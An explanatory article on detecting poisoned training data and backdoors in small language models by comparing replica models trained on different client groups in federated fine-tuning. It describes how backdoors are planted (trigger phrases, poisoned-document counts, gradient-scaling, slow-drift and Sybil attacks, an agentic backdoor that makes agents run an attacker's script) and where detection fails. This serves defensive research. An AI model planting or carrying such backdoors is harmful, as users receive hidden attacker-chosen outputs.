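# Using Disagreement Between Models to Detect Poisoned Training Data in Small Language Models

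## Background: equally good models, poisoned data and small language models

Model multiplicity occurs when several machine-learning models perform about equally well on a task but differ in their parameters or in their answers to individual inputs. Much of the research on it concerns decisions about people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job applicant whom one model rejects but another, just as accurate overall, might have accepted. In computer security, a defender can use multiplicity by training several language models on different portions of the available data and treating an unusual difference between them as a sign that an attacker has tampered with some of that data.

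*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) describes Multi-Model Rotation, the only system built specifically for this purpose. Behfar and Mortier tested it in a small simulation. Poisoned data that reaches only some models should make them differ from the rest. But models trained on clean data also differ from each other, so a difference is evidence of poisoning only when it is larger than clean training would produce.

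### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman first named the phenomenon of equally good models in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to a crime give irreconcilable accounts of it. One of his examples was linear regression. Picking five predictors out of thirty gives about 140,000 candidate equations, and many of them usually fit within 1% of the best one but differ in which variables appear important. In another example, Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

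Research on conflicting answers developed later than research on conflicting explanations. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) traces the term "predictive multiplicity" to a 2020 paper by Marx, Calmon and Ustun, who also worked out how to measure it exactly for linear classifiers.

The formal object behind all this is the Rashomon set. Take a class F of models (say, all networks of one architecture), a loss L that is lower the better a model predicts, a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε of zero or more. The Rashomon set is then

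R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }

The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error is at most ε worse than the reference model's. Researchers choose the tolerance ε, and *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical.

Researchers use different references. The definition in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) is based on a reference model, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) replaces it with the model that best fits the training sample. The choice hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters more when someone may have tampered with the sample, because poisoning changes the best-fitting model but not a reference fixed beforehand.

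Nobody can list the full Rashomon set of a neural network, so researchers usually train a pool of models and keep those within ε of the best one. These form the *empirical* Rashomon set. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, did this with pools of 100 small networks on five classification datasets. The median standard deviation of their estimate of the fraction of models that qualify fell from 0.097 with 10 models to 0.032 with 100. A defender who keeps three or five models therefore sees a tiny and rather haphazard sample of the possible ones.

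### Disagreement and ambiguity

Equal accuracy leaves room for different answers because errors can fall in different places. Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, label five short film reviews as positive or negative:

| Review | Correct label | A | B | C | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great film, see it twice." | positive | positive | positive | positive | 0 of 3 |
| "I expected to hate it and didn't." | positive | **negative** | positive | positive | 2 of 3 |
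| "Dull from start to finish." | negative | negative | negative | negative | 0 of 3 |
| "Not bad at all." | positive | positive | **negative** | positive | 2 of 3 |
| "A masterpiece, if you enjoy naps." | negative | negative | negative | **positive** | 2 of 3 |

Each classifier gets four reviews right out of five, so an accuracy score of 80% cannot tell them apart.

*Pairwise disagreement* on an input is the share of model pairs that give different answers. Black and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) restates it. On the second review, B and C agree but A differs from both, so two of the three pairs disagree and pairwise disagreement is 2/3. The average over the five reviews is (0 + 2/3 + 0 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 5 = 0.4.

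*Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set give different answers. Here that happens on three reviews out of five, so ambiguity is 0.6.

Adding a fourth classifier can raise ambiguity or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, whereas average pairwise disagreement can rise or fall. Ambiguity also treats all inputs on which the models disagree the same, while pairwise disagreement depends on how the vote splits. If one model in ten dissents on an input, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, and disagreement is 0.2; if the ten split evenly, 25 pairs differ, and it is about 0.56. A defender would want to distinguish these cases, since one would expect a single dissenting model if poison had reached only that model.

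Disagreement figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) defines disagreement as twice the probability that two models from the set answer differently. If the two models are drawn independently, so that the same model can come up twice, a two-to-one split among three models has a disagreement of 8/9 under this definition, compared with 2/3 when measured as the share of pairs that disagree.

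Neither measure shows which models are right. If A, B and C had all misclassified the same review, each would still score 80%, but disagreement and ambiguity would both be zero. A large Rashomon set does not guarantee conflict. Apicella and colleagues found that varying the starting weights often produced smaller sets than varying the order of the training data, but more conflict among the models in them.

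Disagreement is easy to calculate when models output labels. But two language models will often continue a sentence differently even when nothing is wrong, so researchers also compare them by *divergence*, a numerical distance between their parameters or between their losses on the same texts. A language model's loss on a text is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next.

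### Same data or different data

The word "multiplicity" covers two situations that a defender has to keep apart.

In the strict sense, the models share their training data and differ only in random seeds or settings. Apicella and colleagues, for example, varied the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), first one at a time and then all together. Ganesh and colleagues, who reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity, report that much of the formal work fixes the dataset, the class of models or both. They think this is too narrow, because choices about collecting and filtering data also shape the final model.

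In the looser sense of multiplicity, the models learn from different samples of one population. Breiman gave an early example, in which removing a random 2–3% of the training data could yield a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Behfar and Mortier also use "multiplicity" this way, since each of their models learns from its own randomly drawn group of devices. As a matter of terminology, a statistician might fairly call this variance, the ordinary sensitivity of a learning method to its sample, and Ganesh and colleagues draw roughly this distinction between variance and multiplicity.

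Models that share all their data also share any poison in it, so differences between them mostly reflect the randomness of training. If the models are trained on different data, the poison may be unevenly distributed among them, but they will also differ because clean samples differ. Behfar and Mortier's analysis includes both poisoning and ordinary variation. In it, the expected distance between two models after a round of training is a sum in which one term comes from the attacker's bias and the others come from the ordinary variation in updates, which remains when there is no attacker.

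Multi-Model Rotation also departs from the strict sense of a Rashomon set by keeping models that perform much worse than the others. Fairness research drops such models from the set and from the study, whereas a model that suddenly performs worse than its siblings is one of the things Multi-Model Rotation looks for.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and adversarial inputs

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes several kinds of poisoning. *Availability* poisoning makes a model worse in general. *Targeted* poisoning makes it err on inputs the attacker chose, and *backdoor* poisoning makes it misbehave whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.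 *Model* poisoning alters the model's parameters, or the updates to them, instead of the training data.

Someone could plant a harmless backdoor by adding a few hundred examples to a collection of recipes, each containing the phrase "open sesame" (one of the three triggers in Behfar and Mortier's simulation) followed by a sentence about penguins. A model trained on the collection would write normal recipes until a user typed that phrase, and then it would write about penguins. An attacker would replace the sentence about penguins with something harmful, such as a false dosage or a link to a fraudulent site.

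A trigger can be a fixed phrase, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also list long templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another. They group attackers by level of access. Some can only add training examples, which is the most common assumption in the literature. Others can edit a model's weights, upload poisoned data to a commercial fine-tuning service, or publish a poisoned adapter, a small set of extra parameters that users download and attach to a model they already have.

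A competent attacker wants a backdoored model to behave normally on inputs without the trigger, and ordinary test sets do not contain the trigger. The poisoned model therefore scores about as well as a clean one and falls inside the same Rashomon set, so no accuracy threshold will exclude it. Comparing models can expose it only through their parameters, their losses on well-chosen texts, or their answers to inputs that happen to contain the trigger.

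An *adversarial input* is an input that someone alters at the time of use to make a model err, which requires no access to the training data. For example, writing "terrib1e" for "terrible" might make a classifier trained only on clean reviews label a negative review as positive. Poison changes the model, so a defender can in principle find it before anyone uses the model. Comparing models can catch an adversarial input only if the defender runs several models on that input, because the input doesn't change the model. A triggered input has features of both poison and adversarial inputs, since it arrives at the time of use but works only because the training data was poisoned.

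### One round of federated averaging

Multi-Model Rotation works in a setting called federated fine-tuning, in which many devices or organisations, the *clients*, adapt a shared model on their own data and send back only the results. The standard method is federated averaging, from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One round goes like this:

1. A central server selects some of the available clients and sends them the current model.
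2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, for one or more passes.
3. Each client returns the new parameters, or the change from the old ones. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each client by its number of examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

The new model is the sum of (n_c / n) × h_c over the selected clients, where n_c is the number of examples client c has, n is the total across the selected clients, and h_c is the parameters client c returns. Suppose one parameter is 1.0, and three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples return 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for it. The new value is 0.25 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the third client returns 2.0 instead, the new value is 1.5.

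Because the clients' data stays private, the server cannot check whether a client trained on clean data. A malicious client can plant a backdoor in its own data and then train exactly as instructed, or it can falsify its update directly. In a *scaled-gradient* attack, the client enlarges its update so that it dominates the average, like the 2.0 above. In a *slow-drift* attack, the client pushes the model slightly in the same direction every round, keeping its updates close to those of honest clients. One attacker can also pose as many clients, which is called a Sybil attack.

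Older defences trim or down-weight the most extreme updates before averaging. Behfar and Mortier argue that this does little against a coordinated group whose updates are all slightly wrong but not extreme. They instead propose keeping several models on the server, all with the same starting parameters, and averaging the updates for each model separately, using its own group of clients.

### Why the models are small

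A small language model is one that people can train or run on modest hardware, which currently means roughly tens of millions to a few billion parameters. DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2, has about 82 million parameters. Meta's OPT-125M has 125 million, and OLMo-1B, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data, has about a billion. All three are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

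Small models help a defender because each copy needs little memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-125M occupies about 250 megabytes, so five copies fit in a laptop's memory, while one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes. Training takes several times more memory than storage, but the ratio between the two models stays similar. Behfar and Mortier ran their simulation, with three models and up to 100 simulated clients, on one workstation. Repeated training from scratch is also feasible, at least for research groups. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses 50 training runs of the Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

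Small models are also more exposed to poisoning because they fit on phones and household devices, where their owners can fine-tune them on unvetted data and over intermittent connections. Heilmann and colleagues contrast this *cross-device* setting, where thousands of clients are available only now and then, with a *cross-silo* one, where ten to a few hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, take part throughout. Cross-silo participants are known organisations, so one that poisons the shared model is easier to identify.

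Small size also has a drawback for the method. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in their seeds. The probabilities became more similar early in training and then diverged. They later converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. So although small models are the easiest for a defender to copy, their clean copies are the least likely to settle on the same predictions.

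## Splitting the training data so that poison can show

A defender first has to decide what to vary between the models. The simplest option is to give every model the same data and change only the random seed. Alternatively, the defender can train each model on its own shard (a disjoint part of the training set), on data from one of several overlapping groups of clients, or on a different supplier's data. Poison makes the models disagree only if it affects them unequally, so the best choice depends on where the poison is, which the defender doesn't know.

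Any dataset could have turned out differently because of labelling mistakes, biased sampling or deliberate poisoning, among other reasons. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) consider all plausible alternative datasets and study how much a prediction could change if the same algorithm learned from another of them. They can calculate the range of possible predictions exactly for linear models with wrong labels. Nobody can do this for a language model, but a defender can train on a few alternative datasets and hope that at least one is free of the poison.

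| What the models differ in | Poison can show if | Poison stays hidden if |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | it is so weak that only some training runs pick it up | every run picks it up |
| Disjoint random shards | some shards hold enough of it to matter and others do not | every shard holds enough, or none does |
| Overlapping client groups | it sits with a minority of clients | it is spread evenly over the clients |
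| Separate suppliers | it came through one or a few suppliers | the suppliers copied it from a common source |

### Why changing the seed is not enough

Models that differ only in their seeds train on the same examples, so if 250 documents pair the same trigger with the same behaviour, every model trains on all 250.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, using three seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean data and number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but with 100 it did not work at any size. If a defender had compared three of the 250-document models that differed only in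 their seeds, all three would have been backdoored.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) examined more closely how many poisoned examples an attack needs to succeed. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to sort prompts into harmless ones and "injections", which try to smuggle in instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples. The poisoned examples were injections that began with a trigger, a reference to a technical standard, and were labelled "benign". With 10 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on 2% of triggered injections in a single run. Average success over three seeds rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 73% with 20 and 100% with 25. Results varied most between seeds at 22 examples, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. This probably overstates the effect of the seed alone, because Lelle's seed also selected which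 prompts to poison.

In this setting, comparing seeds might expose an attacker who used about 20 examples, but the attacker could remove most of the difference by adding five more.

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) describes an attack that does make models with different seeds disagree. The attacker plants a backdoor in a pre-trained model that other people later fine-tune, and ties the trigger to a fixed internal representation instead of a particular label. The label that the trigger produces then depends on the random starting weights of the classifier that each user adds on top, so models with different seeds can label the same triggered input differently. A defender would need an input that contains the trigger to notice this.

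### Counting the clean shards

Disjoint shards at least make it possible for some models never to see the poison. Suppose that r poisoned examples fall independently and at random into k shards. A poisoned example misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/k, so all r of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^r. Adding this up over the k shards gives

expected number of clean shards = k(1 − 1/k)^r

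For 20 shards, the formula gives the following:

| Poisoned examples | Expected clean shards out of 20 | Average number per shard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 250 | 0.00005 | 12.5 |

About half the shards stay clean when they average 0.69 poisoned examples each, or about 14 across 20 shards. A defender would need about 360 shards to keep half of them clean against 250 poisoned examples.

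If an attacker inserted 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, all 20 shards would therefore almost certainly contain some, leaving the defender no clean model for comparison. But each shard would hold only about 12 of them (typically between 7 and 19), which may be too few to have any effect. Both conclusions are inferences, since Souly and colleagues did not split their data this way.

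Whether 12 documents are too few depends on whether the attack's success is determined by the number of poisoned documents or by their share of the training data. A random shard gets a twentieth of the poison and a twentieth of the clean data, so the share stays the same and splitting weakens the attack only if the number matters. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters much more than the share. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, and the backdoor worked in both. When they halved or doubled the clean data for their two smaller models, success still depended on the number of poisoned documents. However, they never tested as little as a twentieth of the data. The smallest model was also the slowest to pick up the backdoor. In charts published by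 Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, it produced gibberish only in the last quarter of training.

If no shard contains enough poison to affect a model, the shard models will behave like clean ones and agree. This is good for a defender who uses those models, for instance by letting them vote. But if the defender trains them only as a check and then trains the released model on the full dataset, that model will see all 250 documents, and the shard models' agreement will have been falsely reassuring.

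Poisoning a model during fine-tuning can take far fewer examples than poisoning it during training from scratch. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". The attack's success rate levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of model or dataset size. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German at a trigger, but only 20 at the highest learning rate they tried. In Lelle's experiments, an attack on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen reached a 58% success rate with five poisoned examples. Whether a dozen poisoned examples per shard are harmless could therefore depend on the setting.

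Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to their fine-tuning results for Llama-3.1-8B. With n training examples, β of them poisoned, attack success is roughly

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The formula gives 86% for 20,000 examples with 250 poisoned, and about 28% for a shard of 1,000 examples with 12 poisoned. Other formulas could describe the same data, so the 28% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a shard model might learn a weakened backdoor rather than none.

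Models trained on random shards should disagree most when the average number of poisoned examples per shard is close to what a model needs to learn the backdoor. Suppose 400 poisoned examples are split at random among 20 shards, each of which otherwise resembles Lelle's dataset. The average is 20 per shard, but chance would spread the counts from about 12 to about 28. Going by Lelle's figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a model trained on a shard with about 12 would barely learn the backdoor, while one trained on a shard with about 28 would learn it completely. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the models would agree because every shard would hold more than enough to teach the backdoor.

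More complicated behaviours take more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script when it encountered a certain kind of file path. In 32 tries per prompt, the attack succeeded at least once on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters and the training data contained only 2,500 poisoned documents, a single 4-billion-parameter model ran the script on 1.4% of prompts.

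So the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every backdoor. The 0.1% poisoning rate in Hu and colleagues' main experiments corresponds to about 500,000 documents, or 25,000 for each of 20 shards. An attacker who needs that many is unlikely to leave any shard free of poison.

### Keeping clients and suppliers together

Random sharding discards useful information about where each example came from. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one of 20 suppliers, splitting the data randomly into 20 shards would put about 12 of them in each. If the defender instead trained one model per supplier, 19 models would be clean and one would be trained on all 250 poisoned documents. This works only if the defender recorded the sources and the attacker controls few of them.

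In federated fine-tuning, the server cannot shuffle the clients' private data, so it can only choose which clients train which model. In Multi-Model Rotation, Behfar and Mortier draw new groups of clients in every round, and the groups may overlap. The method relies on malicious clients being a minority and being unevenly spread across the groups.

Drawing new groups each round also spreads the poison across the models. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and each model gets 10 clients per round. A model has about a one-in-three chance of getting no malicious clients in any one round, but less than a 1% chance of avoiding them for five rounds in a row. After a few rounds, nearly every model will have received some poison, so any difference between them must come from how much each received and when. Fixed groups would leave more models clean, but each model would learn from the same few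 clients throughout.

A defender can also compare models trained by different parties. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes RTTD, a method in which a customer pays several outside servers to run the same training job and compares the results. In 15 test runs with 240 servers in total, the method misjudged one server. The distance measure it uses to compare models works only for classifiers, so a model that generates text would need a different one. Because the servers all run the same job, comparing their results would not reveal poison already in the customer's data.

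TextGuard, a defence for text classifiers, splits the texts themselves by words, so that a short trigger reaches only some of the models.

### When every client has some of the poison

Clients and suppliers that collect data from the same public sources are less independent than they look, because an attacker can poison all their data without controlling any of them. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied this case with 10 honest clients. The clients fine-tuned adapters for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on question-answering data over 100 rounds, and the server averaged the results. Some of the questions contained a trigger, either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "tq", and the answers to those questions included text the attacker had chosen.

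With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5% for both models, both datasets and both kinds of trigger. When Zhao and colleagues spread the poison evenly over all 10 clients, poisoning 2% of the data produced a success rate above 70%, and the rate levelled off near 95% once the share reached 6%. Accuracy on clean questions barely fell.

They also varied how many of the 10 clients had poisoned data, keeping the poison at 10% of each affected client's data. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time with one affected client and more than 60% of the time with four.

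Zhao and colleagues then tried three defences. Krum and FreqFed, which are designed to screen out client updates that look abnormal, kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates and then combines all the updates in a way meant to resist outliers, offered little protection even when fewer than half were affected. All three failed once most clients were affected. Krum and FreqFed are designed to detect a suspicious minority, which at that point was the clean clients.

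To follow the backdoor during training, they measured how much of each round's combined update pointed in the "backdoor direction". They estimated this direction, v, from the difference between the average update of the affected clients and that of the clean ones. If Δ is the combined update and P is the part of it that lies along v, the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio is

‖P‖² / ‖Δ − P‖²

For example, an update that moves 3 units along v and 4 units at right angles to it has a ratio of 9/16, or about 0.56.

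The ratio rose quickly at first because the model still had a high loss on the triggered examples and every affected client pushed the model in the same direction. It peaked while the model was learning the backdoor fastest. It then decayed, because a model that already gives the attacker's answer has little left to learn from the poisoned examples, so the affected clients' updates come to resemble those of clean clients. The peak came earlier when more clients were affected, and it was highest when about half of them were.

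A real defender could not calculate this ratio without already knowing which clients had poisoned data. But the pattern suggests that a defender who compares updates should start early in training. Later, the backdoor is still in the model's parameters, but comparing updates no longer reveals it.

Zhao and colleagues trained only one shared model at a time, but their experiments also suggest when comparing models trained on different groups of clients would expose poison. When one client in 10 was affected, averaging diluted its influence until the attack almost disappeared. If the server had trained separate models on groups of two clients, that client would have supplied half the data for one model. That model would probably have learned the backdoor while the others stayed clean, giving a defender a difference to detect. But when all 10 clients have the same share of poison, every group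 does too, so all the models would learn the backdoor and comparing them would not reveal it.

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B have seven billion parameters, more than most models that people call small. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that smaller models may be harder to backdoor, but the attack success rate on Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model still reached 100%.

When every model has the same poison, a defender can still compare training examples with each other. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, do this inside each client before training begins:

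1. For each of its examples, the client calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the example would push the model's parameters. It uses only a small part of the last layer.
2. The client converts the gradients into frequencies and sorts them into clusters. Poisoned examples tend to end up together because they all link a trigger to the same output, whereas clean questions have many different answers.
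3. The client sends the centre of its largest cluster to the server. The server clusters the centres from all clients and averages those in the largest group.
4. The server returns this average to the clients. Each client adds it to its own gradients, clusters them again and keeps only the examples that fall in the same cluster as the average.

In the main tests, Zhao and colleagues used 25 clients, four datasets and four kinds of attack, with 10% of each client's data poisoned. ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and attack success fell to zero every time.

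The exchange with the server helps clients whose own data are mostly poisoned. In one test, 60% of the clients had such data, from two attackers with different triggers. The clients found 11% of the poisoned examples without the server's average and 99% with it. The method still requires clean data to form the largest group overall, and it fails when poison dominates on every client.

ProtegoFed also worked on models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but it was less precise on the smallest. On Llama-3.2-1B it found 95% of the poisoned examples and cut attack success from 80% to zero, but the reported scores imply that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

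### What splitting costs

Training 20 models on disjoint shards takes no more computation than training one model of the same size on all the data, because in one pass the 20 models together process the same amount of text. Training 20 models with different seeds on all the data takes 20 times as much. But each shard model learns from far less data. By the common rule of thumb that Souly and colleagues followed, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a 600-million-parameter model needs about 12 billion. Splitting those into 20 shards leaves 600 million tokens each, enough for a model with only 30 million parameters. The defender has to accept either undertrained models or much smaller ones, and both will be less accurate. The shortage is even worse for fine-tuning datasets, which are smaller. Lelle's 546 examples, for instance, would leave about 27 per shard.

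Tools that look for poison in the data also work less well when they have fewer examples. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients much as ProtegoFed does, was designed for one central dataset. When Zhao and colleagues had 10 clients each run it on their own data, it found only 49% of the poisoned examples in one test.

Finer splits also make clean models differ more from each other. In Behfar and Mortier's analysis, the expected squared distance between two clean models after one round is inversely proportional to the number of clients that train each of them. It would be 10 times as large for models trained by five clients each as for models trained by 50 each. The part of the squared distance that comes from poison grows by the same factor, so smaller groups do not by themselves make poison stand out more.

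Splitting the data by supplier makes the models differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning, because suppliers rarely provide random samples of the same kind of text. A model trained on medical records and one trained on legal contracts will differ greatly even if nobody has tampered with either dataset.

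## Measuring divergence during distributed fine-tuning

Multi-Model Rotation looks for poison by comparing several copies of one small language model, called replicas. The server trains each replica on updates from a different group of clients and measures how far the replicas diverge.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) had already trained several shared models in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, each on a random subset of the clients, and let the models vote on every answer. Because their subsets stay fixed throughout training, only about 18% of the models would ever include a malicious client if there were 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 10 clients per model. Behfar and Mortier use the models to detect poison instead of voting, and they change the groups every round, so few replicas stay clean for long.

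### How Multi-Model Rotation works

The procedure runs on the server:

1. The server makes several replicas of one model, all with the same parameters, and saves these parameters as a clean checkpoint. Behfar and Mortier tried up to five replicas.
2. In each round, the server draws a random group of clients for each replica from those available. The groups may overlap.
3. The clients in each group fine-tune their replica and return their updates, as in federated averaging.
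4. The server combines the updates for each replica separately, either with a plain average or with a method that trims outliers.
5. At regular intervals, the server saves a consensus of the replicas as a new checkpoint.
6. Also at intervals, the server calculates the distance between every pair of replicas and each replica's loss on a probe set, a fixed set of texts that the server holds.
7. If a distance or a loss crosses its threshold, the server looks for the clients responsible. It can then return to an earlier checkpoint, exclude the suspected clients or give their updates less weight.

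The number of comparisons depends only on the number of replicas, however many clients take part. Three replicas require three pairwise comparisons, and five require ten. Comparing every client with every other would require 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients.

The replicas start with the same parameters. After the first round, each continues from its own parameters, and the procedure resynchronizes them only if an alarm leads to a rollback.

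### Three formulas

Write θᵢ for the list of all parameters of replica i, and ‖θᵢ‖ for its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. The normalised parameter distance between replicas i and j is

‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖² / [½(‖θᵢ‖² + ‖θⱼ‖²)]

Identical replicas have a distance of 0. Two parameter lists of equal length have a distance of 2 if they are at right angles and 4, the maximum, if they point in opposite directions. Behfar and Mortier report some distances far above 4, so those figures cannot come from this formula.

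During fine-tuning, the distance is usually tiny. If training moves each replica by 1% of its original length, in unrelated directions, the distance is about 0.0002. It would be even smaller if the clients trained only an adapter and the server compared whole models, because the frozen parameters are the same in every replica. They add nothing to the numerator but greatly increase the denominator. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained adapters with about 17 million parameters for Llama-2-7B, which has 6.7 billion. In such cases, a defender would do better to compare only the adapters.

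The second measure is the mean absolute loss difference. If Lᵢ(x) is the loss of replica i on text x, it is

average over the probe texts x of |Lᵢ(x) − Lⱼ(x)|

Taking the absolute difference on each text matters because averaging the losses first can hide disagreement. Suppose replica A has losses of 2 and 4 on two probe texts, and replica B has losses of 4 and 2. Both have an average loss of 3, but the mean absolute difference between them is 2. Behfar and Mortier's pseudocode calculates one loss per replica for the whole probe set, so it would not detect this difference.

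Their third formula combines the two measures into a score for each replica:

score of replica i = average over the other replicas j of [α × parameter distance + (1 − α) × loss difference]

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A replica with an unusually high score has moved away from the others. For example, suppose replicas A and B are 0.1 apart on the combined measure and each is 0.5 from C. A and B score 0.3 each, and C scores 0.5. The comparison with C raises the scores of A and B. With only two replicas, the scores are always equal, so they can show that the replicas differ but not which one has changed.

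The two parts of the score are also on different scales. If the parameter distance is 0.0002 and the losses differ by 0.1 on average, then with α = 0.5 the loss difference makes up 99.8% of the score, and doubling the parameter distance would barely change it. A defender would have to rescale both parts first, for instance by dividing each by its usual value in clean training. Behfar and Mortier's pseudocode avoids the problem by using separate thresholds for distances and losses instead of a combined score.

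### What each measure can miss

The parameter distance requires no test texts, so it can in principle respond to a backdoor whose trigger the defender has never seen. But it counts changes to all parameters equally, regardless of how much they affect the model's answers.

*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) compared distances between parameters with distances between outputs. The researchers trained a small image classifier from three random starting points. The parameters began far apart and moved further apart, while the outputs began almost the same and changed in similar ways until late in training. Within a single run, a parameter change of a given size altered the outputs more in early passes through the data than in later ones. The same parameter distance between two replicas could therefore correspond to a larger difference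 in outputs in an early round than in a late one.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for language models. The basic experiment was to copy a partly trained network, alter one copy slightly and then train both copies on the same data in the same order. The researchers measured how far apart the copies' final parameters were. They also measured the *loss barrier*, the largest extra loss on a straight path from one set of parameters to the other. A high barrier means the two copies have settled on different solutions. Larger distances went with higher barriers in small image classifiers, but the two had little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models.

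The loss difference measures behaviour directly, but only on the probe texts. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the average difference between two networks' outputs to within a few percent. A probe set of that size may therefore be enough to detect a general decline in quality, but a backdoor affects only rare inputs. If one text in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random probe set of 300 texts has about a 3% chance of including it. Even then, a loss difference of 3 on that text would add only 0.01 to the average.

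| Change in one replica | Parameter distance | Loss difference on the probe set |
|---|---|---|
| It learns a backdoor whose trigger is not in the probe set | may rise | stays about the same |
| It gets worse at ordinary text through a small change in its parameters | barely rises | rises |
| Its parameters change a lot with little effect on its outputs | rises | stays about the same |

Some backdoors could escape both measures. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives mathematical constructions of backdoors that no efficient test can detect by querying the model or, for some kinds of model, even with access to all the parameters. These constructions require the attacker to train the whole model, whereas a malicious client controls only some of the updates to a replica. They therefore do not show that a client could plant an undetectable backdoor.

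### Why poison can push replicas apart

Behfar and Mortier's first theorem gives the expected squared distance between two replicas after one round of training. Both replicas start the round with the same parameters, and each receives updates from n clients drawn independently at random. A share p of all clients is malicious.

An honest client returns g plus random noise, where g is the average honest update. A malicious client returns g + b plus random noise, where b is the bias that the attacker adds. Let v_h and v_m be the noise variance of honest and malicious clients, meaning the average squared length of the noise across all parameters together. The result then follows in six steps:

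1. The average update from a randomly drawn client is (1 − p)g + p(g + b) = g + pb.
2. Apart from noise, an honest update differs from this average by −pb, and a malicious one differs from it by (1 − p)b.
3. The average squared difference, V, is therefore (1 − p)(p²‖b‖² + v_h) + p((1 − p)²‖b‖² + v_m). The two terms that contain b add up to p(1 − p)‖b‖², so V = p(1 − p)‖b‖² + p·v_m + (1 − p)·v_h.
4. Averaging n independent updates divides the variance by n, which leaves V/n for each replica.
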